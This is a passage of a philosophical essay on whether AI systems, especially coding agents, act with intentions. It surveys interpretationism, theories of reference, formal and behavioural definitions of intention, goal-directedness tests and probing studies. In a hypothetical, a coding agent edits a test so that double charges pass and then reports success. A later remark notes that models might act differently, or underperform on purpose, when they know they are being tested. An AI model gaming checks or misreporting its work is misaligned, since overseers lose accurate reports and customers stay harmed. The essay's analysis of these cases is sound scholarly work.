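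The oddness also depends on the subject of the sentence. "The ventricle is contracting to pump blood to the lungs, but it doesn't intend to pump blood" makes sense. "The cat is crouching to stay out of sight, but it doesn't intend to stay out of sight" is harder to judge, and people who disagree about animal intentions will probably disagree about it. In all three cases we explain what something is doing by what it is for, but whether we also infer an intention depends on what else we believe about women, ventricles and cats.

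## Arguments over whether AI systems have intentions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice, and the agent opens a file called checkout.py. If a colleague asks why, the programmer can say, "It's opening the file because it's fixing a bug." We explain a cat's movements in the same way when we say that it is slinking because it is stalking a bird. The agent, unlike the cat, could also explain itself in good English, but a fluent explanation does little to show intention. In one experiment, people explained choices they had never made after the experimenter switched the photographs they had picked.

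A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that such a model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is roughly a word. The system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a coding agent, some of this text consists of commands, such as one to open a file. Another program runs the commands and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

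### Which conditions are disputed

Opening the file serves the larger action of fixing the bug if the faulty code is in that file. The agent is already fixing the bug, since it has run the shop's tests and reproduced the double charge. It can be fixing the bug even if it never succeeds, and even while it waits for a test to finish.

It is harder to say whether the same agent is both opening the file and fixing the bug. The programmer might also say "I'm fixing the double charge" while the coding agent works. If she is the only one fixing it, the agent is opening the file because *she* is fixing a bug. That isn't a means-end rationalization, just as it wasn't one when the man in the kitchen broke eggs because his sister was making an omelette. It is also unclear what "it" refers to. The same model may be writing poems for thousands of other people at that moment, so perhaps only this session,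 with its tools, is fixing the bug.

The "because" is also disputed, since a step can serve a larger action without being taken for that reason. A sceptic can say that the agent opens checkout.py only because programmers in its training data usually opened similar files at similar points. Even if the agent does open the file for the sake of the fix, this doesn't show that it has a reason for doing so, since a ventricle contracts for the sake of pumping blood without having a reason.

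*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about these systems to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition. That seems true of the arguments about intention, since several of them would divide philosophers in the same way if the question were about cats.

### Explaining behaviour well

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by attributing them to it. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Philosophers usually count Davidson as an interpretationist too, though his view of animals shows he didn't think a successful explanation was always enough.

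Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the view to chatbots of the GPT-4 generation. They say that a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" fails because we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" does much better because it lets us predict, for example, that she won't want another after she has drunk several.

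"It's fixing a bug" also explains the coding agent's actions well. It lets us predict that the agent will look for the payment code elsewhere if checkout.py is empty, and that it will run the tests again after changing anything. In principle we could work this out from the billions of numbers that make up the model, but nobody could do it in practice. An interpretationist will conclude that the agent intends to fix the bug.

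A system can fool us into thinking it has intentions when it has none. Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Even if ELIZA convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs, we could explain its behavior more accurately by saying that it looked up stock replies, because that would also predict its mistakes. We can explain a seedling's bending just as easily by its response to light as by a wish for light. But Lederman and Mahowald accept that rabbits, spiders and fish may well have intentions, and stress that on this view a system can have them without being conscious or intelligent.

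For an interpretationist, the grounding claim is almost true by definition. If "because it's fixing a bug" belongs to a good enough explanation of what the agent does, that settles whether the agent intends to fix the bug. But one sentence about one file isn't a good enough explanation. A good enough explanation also has to fit what the agent does next and do better than rival explanations.

An obvious objection is that being able to predict something by treating it as having intentions doesn't mean that it has them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, calls such attributions predictive and pragmatic. An interpretationist will ask what else the sister has that makes her intention real. Possible answers include consciousness and an awareness of her reasons, but all are disputed, and interpretationism is attractive partly because it avoids them. Lederman and Mahowald point out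 that people rightly attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years while being wrong about what went on in their heads. This is a good reason to think that we can know about intentions without knowing about brains, but a weaker reason to think that what goes on inside doesn't matter.

### Names that nobody had used before

Some people compare language models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on meaning that human authors have put into texts. Lederman and Mahowald defend this comparison. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even if the page got into the machine by accident. They argue that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from the text it learned from.

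But they think the comparison fails when a model makes up a name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. On a standard theory, due to Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something by it. So if these names refer, it is natural to conclude that the model intended to refer to something by them.

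Someone who prefers the library can look for a human being to supply the intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply it, but models that nobody has trained in this way also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The model's creators might supply it, but another team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
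- The user might supply it, but a random generator could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader might supply it, but readers can also find a sentence in marks that the wind has left in sand.

A rival answer is that the intention belongs to a group rather than to any individual. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a bank's messages to customers called Samuel. Each message refers to a particular Samuel, even if no employee has him in mind, because the bank and its clients share a standing intention that such messages refer to particular people. Perhaps the people who make and use chatbots share a similar intention. Lederman and Mahowald could again appeal to the random prompt, which no user wrote. But it is hard to have a firm opinion about whether a name refers to anyone when no person meant anything by the prompt or the answer. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that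 the new names are some evidence of intentions, and they have some sympathy for the view that the names don't refer at all.

The argument gives only limited support to the claim that our coding agent has intentions. Suppose the agent writes a new function and calls it charge_once. The name picks out the function because of the rules of the programming language, and would do so even if random keystrokes had produced the code. If the agent later mentions charge_once in a message to the programmer, the case is more like that of Marion Starlight. But even if it then intends to refer to the function, it doesn't follow that it wrote the function intending to fix the bug.

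### What a model represents and what it tends to do

In a paper first circulated in 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think that beliefs and desires require both.

Their main example of representation is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probe could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When the researchers excluded from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others. This makes it unlikely that the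 model had simply memorized sequences of moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude firmly that language models represent the world. This conclusion concerns beliefs, or an ingredient of beliefs, and doesn't settle whether the models have intentions. A map represents a city but has no intentions. Likewise, a probe might show that the coding agent represents the payment code as being in checkout.py, and we still wouldn't know whether it was opening the file in order to fix anything.

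To judge whether AI systems have desires and intentions, we have to look at what they tend to do. Some of the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite comes from older chatbots playing economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After GPT-4 had played the proposer, it tended to ask for less when it played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein find this kind of behaviour suggestive, though a chatbot trained on a lot of writing about fairness might do the same without pursuing any goal.

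Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a plan as a list and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein say that an interpretationist would naturally call the current plan an intention. Such a plan certainly looks more like one of Bratman's plan-like states than anything the man had when he caught the ball that suddenly flew past. But programmers also write such lists, and a model could copy the habit from them without the list affecting what it did afterwards.

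One complication Goldstein and Levinstein mention is that agents start each session without remembering earlier ones, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. This matters if we want to know whether an agent has a character or long-term aims, but an intention to fix a bug may only need to last twenty minutes, and the sister's intention to make an omelette was also brief. Another complication is that an agent's behaviour depends on a mix of its training, the instructions of the company that runs it and the user's request. A plumber may likewise be influenced by his own caution, a boss who wants to save money and a customer in a hurry, and he still intends to mend the tap.

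They take instability more seriously. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by whatever means are available. They suggest that each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, or that all the sessions may share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. In our example, if the session is a separate agent, fixing the bug may be its final goal. If the agent is trying to please the programmer, it is fixing the bug for that further purpose, and "because it's fixing a bug" is a non-final rationalization. In both cases, it intends to fix the bug.

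Neither suggestion would help if the instability occurred within a single session. If the agent stopped working on the double charge as soon as it came across some untidy comments, we would no longer say that it was fixing anything. Long tasks are a better test than conversations because they give the agent more opportunities to get sidetracked. Goldstein and Levinstein find the competence of coding agents hard to dismiss, but they leave open whether models have the dispositions that desires and intentions require.

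### Whose goal is it?

The programmer already wanted the double charges to stop when the agent first received information about them. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), argues that the goals of AI systems always come from people in this way. Her example is a program that monitors its users' mental health and suggests that they seek help. It can recognize warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when uncertain, it may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm. How the software works can't fully explain this caution, because the designers chose the goal of getting people to seek help. Popa allows that a system might set itself goals, but regards these as sub-goals that serve the ones people gave it.

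One reply is that the man at the pump is carrying out somebody else's plan, but he is still pumping in order to poison the household. Popa could answer that the man was able to make the plan his own because he already cared about who governed the country, whereas an AI system has only the concerns its designers gave it. But people don't choose what they care about from nothing either. If the sister's parents had deliberately brought her up to enjoy cooking for others, she would still intend to make the omelette. So it seems that a goal can be someone's own even if someone else gave it to them.

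Popa's remark about sub-goals also makes the same-agent condition easier to meet when the larger action is an intermediate step. The agent is opening checkout.py because it is looking for the code that charges the card. The programmer isn't looking for that code, and may never have heard of the file. Even if only she was fixing the bug, we could still explain opening the file by a larger action of the agent's own. This was less obvious in 2021, when Popa cited a review that found that most systems didn't identify goals for themselves.

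Popa's main concern is responsibility, and her argument here is stronger. If the shop's customers lose money, we shouldn't blame the software and forget the people who built and used it. But Popa herself attributes a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, which requires only that something distinct from its surroundings does things by itself according to a goal or norm. We can accept her view of responsibility and still say that the coding agent is fixing a bug.

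### Commitments and choices

Keshet argues more broadly that a system can't be morally responsible unless it can make commitments. To do that, its states must mean something to the system itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way. A thermometer that gives the wrong reading is broken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Someone who intends to keep a promise can also later recognize that she has kept it, or decide to disown it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, including "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

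Picking a token at random isn't making a choice, but a purposeful action can have random parts. A man who has lost his keys may toss a coin to decide which room to try first. If he then goes to the kitchen, he goes because he is looking for his keys. So sampling an AI agent's words from a probability distribution doesn't rule out that it is acting for a purpose, though we won't find the purpose in the sampling.

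Keshet also describes training as learning to predict text that people wrote, and says that sampling plays no part in it. This fits the first phase of training, but developers usually add a second in which the model generates answers and they reinforce the better ones. With a coding agent, they can reinforce the attempts that pass the tests. The agent's tendency to open the right file may then exist partly because doing so led to working code. On Millikan's account of function, that would be a reason to say that the step is *for* fixing bugs, and not just typical of people who fix them. Having that function wouldn't yet amount to an intention, since the same account applies to the ventricle.

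Suppose the agent changes a line of code, runs the tests and sees the double charge again. It writes that the change was a mistake, undoes it and tries another. From the outside, this looks much like recognizing a failure and disowning what one did. Keshet would say that such behaviour doesn't establish that anything means something *to* the agent. That is true, but it is then difficult to know what would. He suggests that meaning must be grounded in sensory or bodily contact with the world. The coding agent has limited contact with the files it changes, because it finds out whether the changes worked, but as far as we know it doesn't experience anything.

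Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which intention may not require. A cat isn't to blame for catching a bird, but most philosophers now accept that it acts, and Anscombe thought it acted with an intention. If a cat can have an intention, an agent could have one without being able to promise anything. But if intending requires being able to answer for what one does, Keshet's argument counts against the coding agent having intentions, and probably against the cat having them too.

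### Intending to say something

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. In their example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else thinks she means the baseball bat, but most of us would still say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so their output is meaningless, like a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of a sentence.

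Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar connection between meaning and intention but reason in the opposite direction from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They say that a model probably has intentions because its new names seem to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's words don't mean anything because it has no intentions. Their standard for having an intention is low, since an intention can be *implicit*, which means that the speaker needn't be able to state it as long as the right thought explains what she says.

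One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then updates the numbers for each word, layer by layer, using the words before it. By the time it predicts the next word, it can have encoded "bat" differently in "the cricketer's bat" and "the cave's bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still rely on their more general point that any set of numbers has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the firing of neurons also has infinitely many possible interpretations, and that doesn't prevent Sita from meaning the animal.

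They also say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token, because its developers trained it to do that. This confuses what a process selects for with what the resulting creature intends. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the sister isn't making an omelette in order to leave descendants.

Their most interesting argument involves an imagined language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on texts in that language would end up with exactly the same numbers inside it as one trained on English, so the meanings seem to make no difference to the model. This argument is strong for a model that learns only from text, but weaker for an agent whose developers also train it on whether its code works. If "delete" saved files and "save" deleted them, the code would get different test results,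 which would change the training.

Even if the coding agent's words were meaningless, that wouldn't show that it had no intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who recites French sentences without knowing any French. We may wonder whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but we don't doubt that she has beliefs and desires. And the agent's command opens checkout.py whether or not the word "open" means anything when the agent uses it.

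Critics of the early chatbots also argued from *speech acts*, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for things we do by speaking, such as promising and warning. They said that speaking is acting and acting requires an intention, so a chatbot that has no intentions isn't speaking. To show that it has none, they pointed out that we don't distinguish between a chatbot that malfunctions and one that gives a wrong answer on purpose. In their view, a chatbot can only be accurate or inaccurate, whereas a police officer can either misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number.

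This is a useful test, but coding agents make its result less certain. Suppose our agent can't stop the double charge, so it edits the shop's test to ignore double charges and reports that all tests pass. Unlike an agent that misspells a function's name, this one has failed to fix the bug but has competently done something else, and "it edited the test because it was getting the tests to pass" looks like a good explanation. The critic may reply that this is still a malfunction because nobody designed the agent to do it and it has no goals of its own. But that argument depends on where goals come from, and we have already seen that an agent can act on a goal somebody else gave it.

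### Something like an intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?" in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*. He asks whether anything inside a language model functions as an intention. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists the five features he looks for, which come largely from Bratman. An intention functions to make the world match it. It can concern the distant future, and it can be abstract, so that many different outcomes would satisfy it. It involves some commitment, meaning it is fairly stable, fits with one's other intentions and ends deliberation. It also plays a central part in planning.

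Williams considers two kinds of internal state. The first, a *function vector*, represents a task and can cause the model to perform it. A model shown a few examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "up, down", will usually continue the task when given another word, and researchers can obtain the function vector by averaging the activity of the parts of the model that matter most for this. The second, an *output feature*, directly affects how probable particular words are. Researchers have studied output features in models that write rhyming couplets, where the last word has to rhyme.

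According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds that both kinds of state can represent something abstract, but that the evidence supports only some of the five features. In his abstract on PhilPeople, Williams describes the representations as resembling intentions in many respects but differing from human intentions in important ways.

This seems right, and it suggests that "Does it have intentions?" may not have a single answer. But a state that makes a model produce opposites or find a rhyme is still quite different from a plan to fix a bug, which has to last through many steps and distractions. A coding agent may keep part of its plan outside the model, in the list it wrote at the beginning, but that needn't count against its having an intention. Anscombe's shopper had his plan on paper, and it was still his plan because he was using the list to decide what to buy.

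Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside models can settle such questions. Much of their argument is about belief. Researchers have looked for an internal difference between sentences that a model treats as true and those it treats as false. But some early probes that worked on ordinary statements failed on statements containing "not", and it is hard to tell whether a probe has found "true" or only "widely believed by experts". In the Othello research, the results also depended heavily on whether the researchers classified squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

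Even a reliable probe might not distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which is Bratman's term for treating it as settled for practical purposes. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the case, without believing it. We can tell the difference because she would stop relying on his innocence if the stakes or the setting changed, for instance if he asked to look after her children. Friedman and Duede conclude that we need to combine the internal evidence with observations of how a model behaves in many circumstances.

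Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about looking inside, because researchers can inspect everything in a model, which they can't do with a brain. But inspection alone doesn't settle how to describe what they find. Suppose an internal state was active whenever our agent was working on the double charge, and the agent stopped working when researchers suppressed that state. The state might be an intention to fix the bug or an intention to get the tests to pass. Either would lead the agent to open checkout.py, as long as the tests pass only when customers pay once. If a test passed while customers were still paying twice, and the agent could see this, it would keep working if it intended to fix the bug and stop if it intended only to get the tests to pass.

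## Tests of whether an AI system takes one step for the sake of another

Suppose the coding agent opens checkout.py because it is fixing the double charge. If it learns that someone has already fixed the fault, it should leave the file alone. If it finds the file locked, it should look for another way to stop the double charge. It should stop working when customers are no longer charged twice. In general, if a system does A for the sake of B, we should expect it to drop A if B is already done, replace A if something blocks it, and stop when B is done.

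These signs can be missing even when A is for the sake of B. The agent might not notice that the fault is gone, or have a second reason to open the file. The man who caught a ball flying past him probably wouldn't have tried anything else if he had missed.

Some of these signs can appear without intention. A thermostat turns the boiler off when the room is warm, whether the boiler or the sun has warmed it. An ordinary thermostat does nothing else to heat the room if the boiler breaks, but engineers could easily add a back-up heater that would then switch on. The signs are therefore stronger evidence of intention when a system gets round obstacles that nobody prepared it for.

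### If the outcome were guaranteed

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn the first of these signs into a definition. Roughly, an agent acts intending to cause an outcome if some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent, had that alternative been certain to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't want to water them.

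More precisely, they compare *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and EU the expected utility of a policy, which is how good its results are for the agent on average. The agent intends an outcome O if, for some π′:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with O fixed as it would be under π)

Suppose opening a gate is worth −1 to a robot and going through it is worth 10. Opening the gate and going through is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, while walking up to the gate without opening it is worth 0, because the gate is shut. If the gate were certain to be open, the robot could go through without opening it, which would be worth 10. Since this is more than 9, the robot opens the gate with the intention that it be open.

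The gate also squeaks. If we guaranteed the squeak but left the gate shut, walking up to it would still be worth 0, so the robot doesn't intend the squeak. If we guaranteed both the squeak and the open gate, walking on would be worth 10 again. To keep this from making the squeak count as intended, Ward and colleagues require the set of guaranteed outcomes to be as small as possible. Guaranteeing the open gate is enough by itself, so the squeak is left out of the set.

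They allow sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were certain to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. If she were certain to get two, keeping it would be worth 8, so she would not. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest sufficient set, and she intends all three because each belongs to such a set. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she does not intend this because it belongs to no such set.

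The result depends on which alternatives we consider. If the robot's only alternative were to stay where it was, an open gate would not help it, and the definition would imply that it intended to earn the 10 but not to have the gate open. To get the right answer, we have to include an alternative in which the robot could use the open gate.

### How this differs from Anscombe's account

Anscombe looks for the intention in what the agent is doing and explains one action by a larger one, whereas Ward and colleagues look for it in what the agent believes and values and explain an action by an outcome, such as the gate being open. A causalist could accept most of their account. Their account also doesn't require the robot to know what it is doing or be able to answer the question "Why?".

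Some of these differences are deliberate. Ward and colleagues say they are defining only the intention with which an agent acts, not intentional action or intention for the future. Their definition therefore doesn't need to cover someone who is doodling for no particular reason.

A more serious difference arises when a step is part of the larger action rather than a cause of it. If I knock on your door because I am respecting your privacy, we can't ask whether I would still knock if I were guaranteed to respect it, since I can't respect it while barging in. The definition is also about policies an agent has chosen, so it can't help with Davidson's climber, where the difficulty was to explain why he didn't choose to let go.

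### Fixing the outcome and watching

We usually can't directly observe what an AI system believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we hold that outcome fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that does what is best for it in every variation of its environment and changes its policy only to do strictly better. No real system fully meets these conditions, but they think the behavioural definition is still useful in practice.

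They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had never been running in order to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was in front of it. In the original levels, both agents would have run to the right and picked up the coin.

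Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana" and had the user ask what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, which shows that it wasn't reacting to just any mention of fruit. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas. In these cases, GPT-4 dropped a step when the end was already secured and moved on from a step once it was complete.

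In another test, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized this all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. This is a general problem with testing language models by telling them things, so the results that look more natural are also weaker evidence of intention.

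*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches to measuring how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues ask how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is maximizing some utility. Everitt and colleagues take the system's capabilities into account, so that it doesn't seem aimless merely because it is bad at the task.

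### Probably getting there

Another approach measures how likely an agent is to reach an end. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) watch an agent and count how often it takes each action in each situation, and what happens next. From these counts they build a *policy graph*, which links situations by actions and their probabilities. A person then proposes a "desire", which is a kind of situation and an action to perform in it, such as standing at the counter with soup and serving it. This measure defines the agent's intention as the probability that it will get into that situation and perform that action.

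Suppose our robot opens the gate 75 per cent of the time, and goes on to collect the reward 80 per cent of the times it does so. Before it opens the gate, its intention to collect the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Afterwards, it is 0.8. The user also chooses a threshold, say 0.5, below which the method doesn't attribute an intention. Under this method, the robot opened the gate because it was collecting the reward, since opening the gate raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

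But probabilities can rise in the same way without any purpose. Suppose a machine moves one square left or right along a corridor after each toss of a coin. There is an exit at the left end and a button on the floor at the right end, five squares away. When the machine is three squares from the exit and two from the button, its chance of reaching the button first is 0.6. If it moves one square right, the chance rises to 0.8. These are the same numbers as the robot's, so by this method we would conclude that the machine moved right in order to press the button, when it moved right because the coin came up heads. The machine would go on tossing its coin even if we pressed the button ourselves and held it down.

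Side effects are also a problem for a test that infers intention from how likely an outcome is. The gate squeaks whenever the robot opens it, so the robot is as likely to make it squeak as to open it, even if it intends only to open it. And an agent can intend something that it will probably fail to do. Albert Pujols failed in most of his attempts to get a hit, so with a threshold of 0.5 we would have to deny that he intended to get one.

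Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on agents playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook onion soup together. In one layout, one agent mostly cooked and the other mostly served. An agent that acted at random scored extremely poorly on the measure, so high scores aren't automatic in this game. In another case, an agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot, and the method assigned it an intention of only 0.505 to serve the soup. The value was low because the agent's partner often picked up a dish too and got stuck holding it, and the agent then often let the partner serve. The value therefore helps predict what the agent will do. The researchers admit that such attributions may not be strictly correct, but defend them as practical.

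Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of her doctoral research, objects that the measure doesn't separate how much an agent is drawn to an end from how easy the end is to reach. She proposes comparing the measure with the agent's "potential intention", the highest probability of reaching the end that the agent could achieve if it chose every action with that end in view. For the coin-tossing machine, this would be 1, since it could go straight to the button. The gap between 0.6 and 1 would show that the machine isn't doing all it can to reach the button. But the comparison wouldn't help with the squeak, because whatever makes opening the gate more likely makes the squeak equally likely.

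### What people like to hear

Montese's example is a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in, which we might explain by saying that the car was avoiding a collision. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to such explanations in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They asked 54 people to watch short driving scenarios, 14 in all, and explain what a particular vehicle did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. They tended to find an explanation better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to be about a purpose. Participants mentioned mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

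This is evidence about which explanations people prefer, not about whether cars have intentions. People might find "to avoid a collision" satisfying even if the car had braked because of a faulty sensor. They also gave lower ratings to counterfactual explanations, which describe how things could have gone differently. Yet to find out whether the car was avoiding a collision, we need to check counterfactual claims such as "It would have kept going if the other car had stayed in its lane."

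### Different goals, same behaviour

Even after careful checks, several goals may still fit a system's behavior. Our robot would open the gate for a reward of 10 or a reward of 2. We could tell these apart by raising the penalty for opening the gate to 5, but we still wouldn't know whether the robot's goal was the reward or just getting to the other side. We could move the reward to find out, and so on for any goals that remain.

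In 2025 several philosophers and computer scientists argued that this problem limits what we can infer about an AI system's goals from its behaviour. According to a summary by Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard think behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or underspecified, when the system is uncertain, and when several agents are involved. Bellot and colleagues prove strict limits on what we can infer about a system's goals if its picture of the world is inaccurate, or if it faces conditions unlike those in which we observed it. A 2016 result shows that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under conditions that language models don't meet: the agent sees everything, pursues its goal perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and we can design those environments as we like.

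Test results are also harder to interpret if the system can tell that we are testing it. A system with a goal we would disapprove of might behave well, or deliberately perform poorly, to serve that goal.

People's behaviour is also consistent with many different goals, yet we often know what they are trying to do. The man in the kitchen needs to rule out only the other aims his sister is likely to have, and he can judge which those are from what he knows about human wants. We have much less knowledge of this kind about AI systems, so the possibilities we can't exclude by observation matter more, and it makes sense to examine the systems' internal workings as well.

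### The key without a door

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and a goal, and asked it to move to the goal one square at a time. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. The model picked up the key in all 100 of these runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs.

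This is good evidence that the model usually got the key because it was getting through the door. But the rate was still 17 per cent without a door, and three quarters of the model's mistaken moves in these grids were towards the useless key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes to the goal, the model collected a useless key on one of them in about 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So even when there was a door, the model may have gone to the key partly because of this association, and we can't tell from a single run how much the door and the association each contributed.

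In a summary for general readers, Arghal and colleagues write that an agent may fail because it has the wrong objective, misunderstands the situation or can't work out the right steps, and that these failures can look very similar from outside. To separate them, they trained probes to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the grid had been as the probe showed it. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have been attempts to reach the goal based on a wrong picture of the grid.

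Another test used probes trained to predict the model's next moves. Just before the model started reasoning, one probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This suggests that the model plans ahead to some extent, though not in much detail.

However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once and at particular places in the text. They say they have not yet established a causal link between the representations and the behaviour. We would need one to say that the model moved as it did because of what it represented.

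### Preparing for a rhyme

Better evidence of a causal link comes from a simpler task. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied how language models write the second line of a rhyming couplet. They divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents something about a later word, such as its rhyme, before reaching it. In *backward planning*, the model uses this representation to choose the words in between. This is close to our question, because it concerns whether the model writes the earlier words for the sake of the later one.

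The researchers recorded a model's average internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and subtracted it from the average for another, such as "-ight". They then added the difference only at the end of the first line while the model was writing a couplet. In one example, the first line ended with "wing" and the model's second line began "Soaring above". The model continued with "where true joy will sing" without the change and "bathed in a golden light" with it, so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

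The researchers also tested whether the words in between helped to produce the rhyme. They gave the model the second line alone, without its last word, and asked it to supply one. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in between had made that ending more likely. The effect appeared in all 23 models tested, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but it was weaker in the smaller ones. In one model, the researchers could reproduce most of the effect in four examples by changing just two of the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

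These results show that the earlier words serve the rhyme and that the model writes them because of something inside it that represents the rhyme. A high probability of rhyming would not show this by itself. This causal link is roughly what a causalist looks for. A defender of Davidson would also want a desire, and it is unclear what would count as one in the model.

Maar and colleagues found something similar when models answered questions. When they steered a model from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart", it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. They count this as backward planning too. But someone who says "an eye" says "an" because she is about to say "eye" and English requires "an" before it, not in order to say "eye". A step can depend on what is coming next without being a means to it, so the couplets are the better example.

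### Asking the model

We can't rely on a model's own account of why it did something. Maar and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote out reasoning that supported those answers but hadn't led to them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether models can report on their own internal states. For a report to count, it must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it, although the paper reports only indirect evidence of this.

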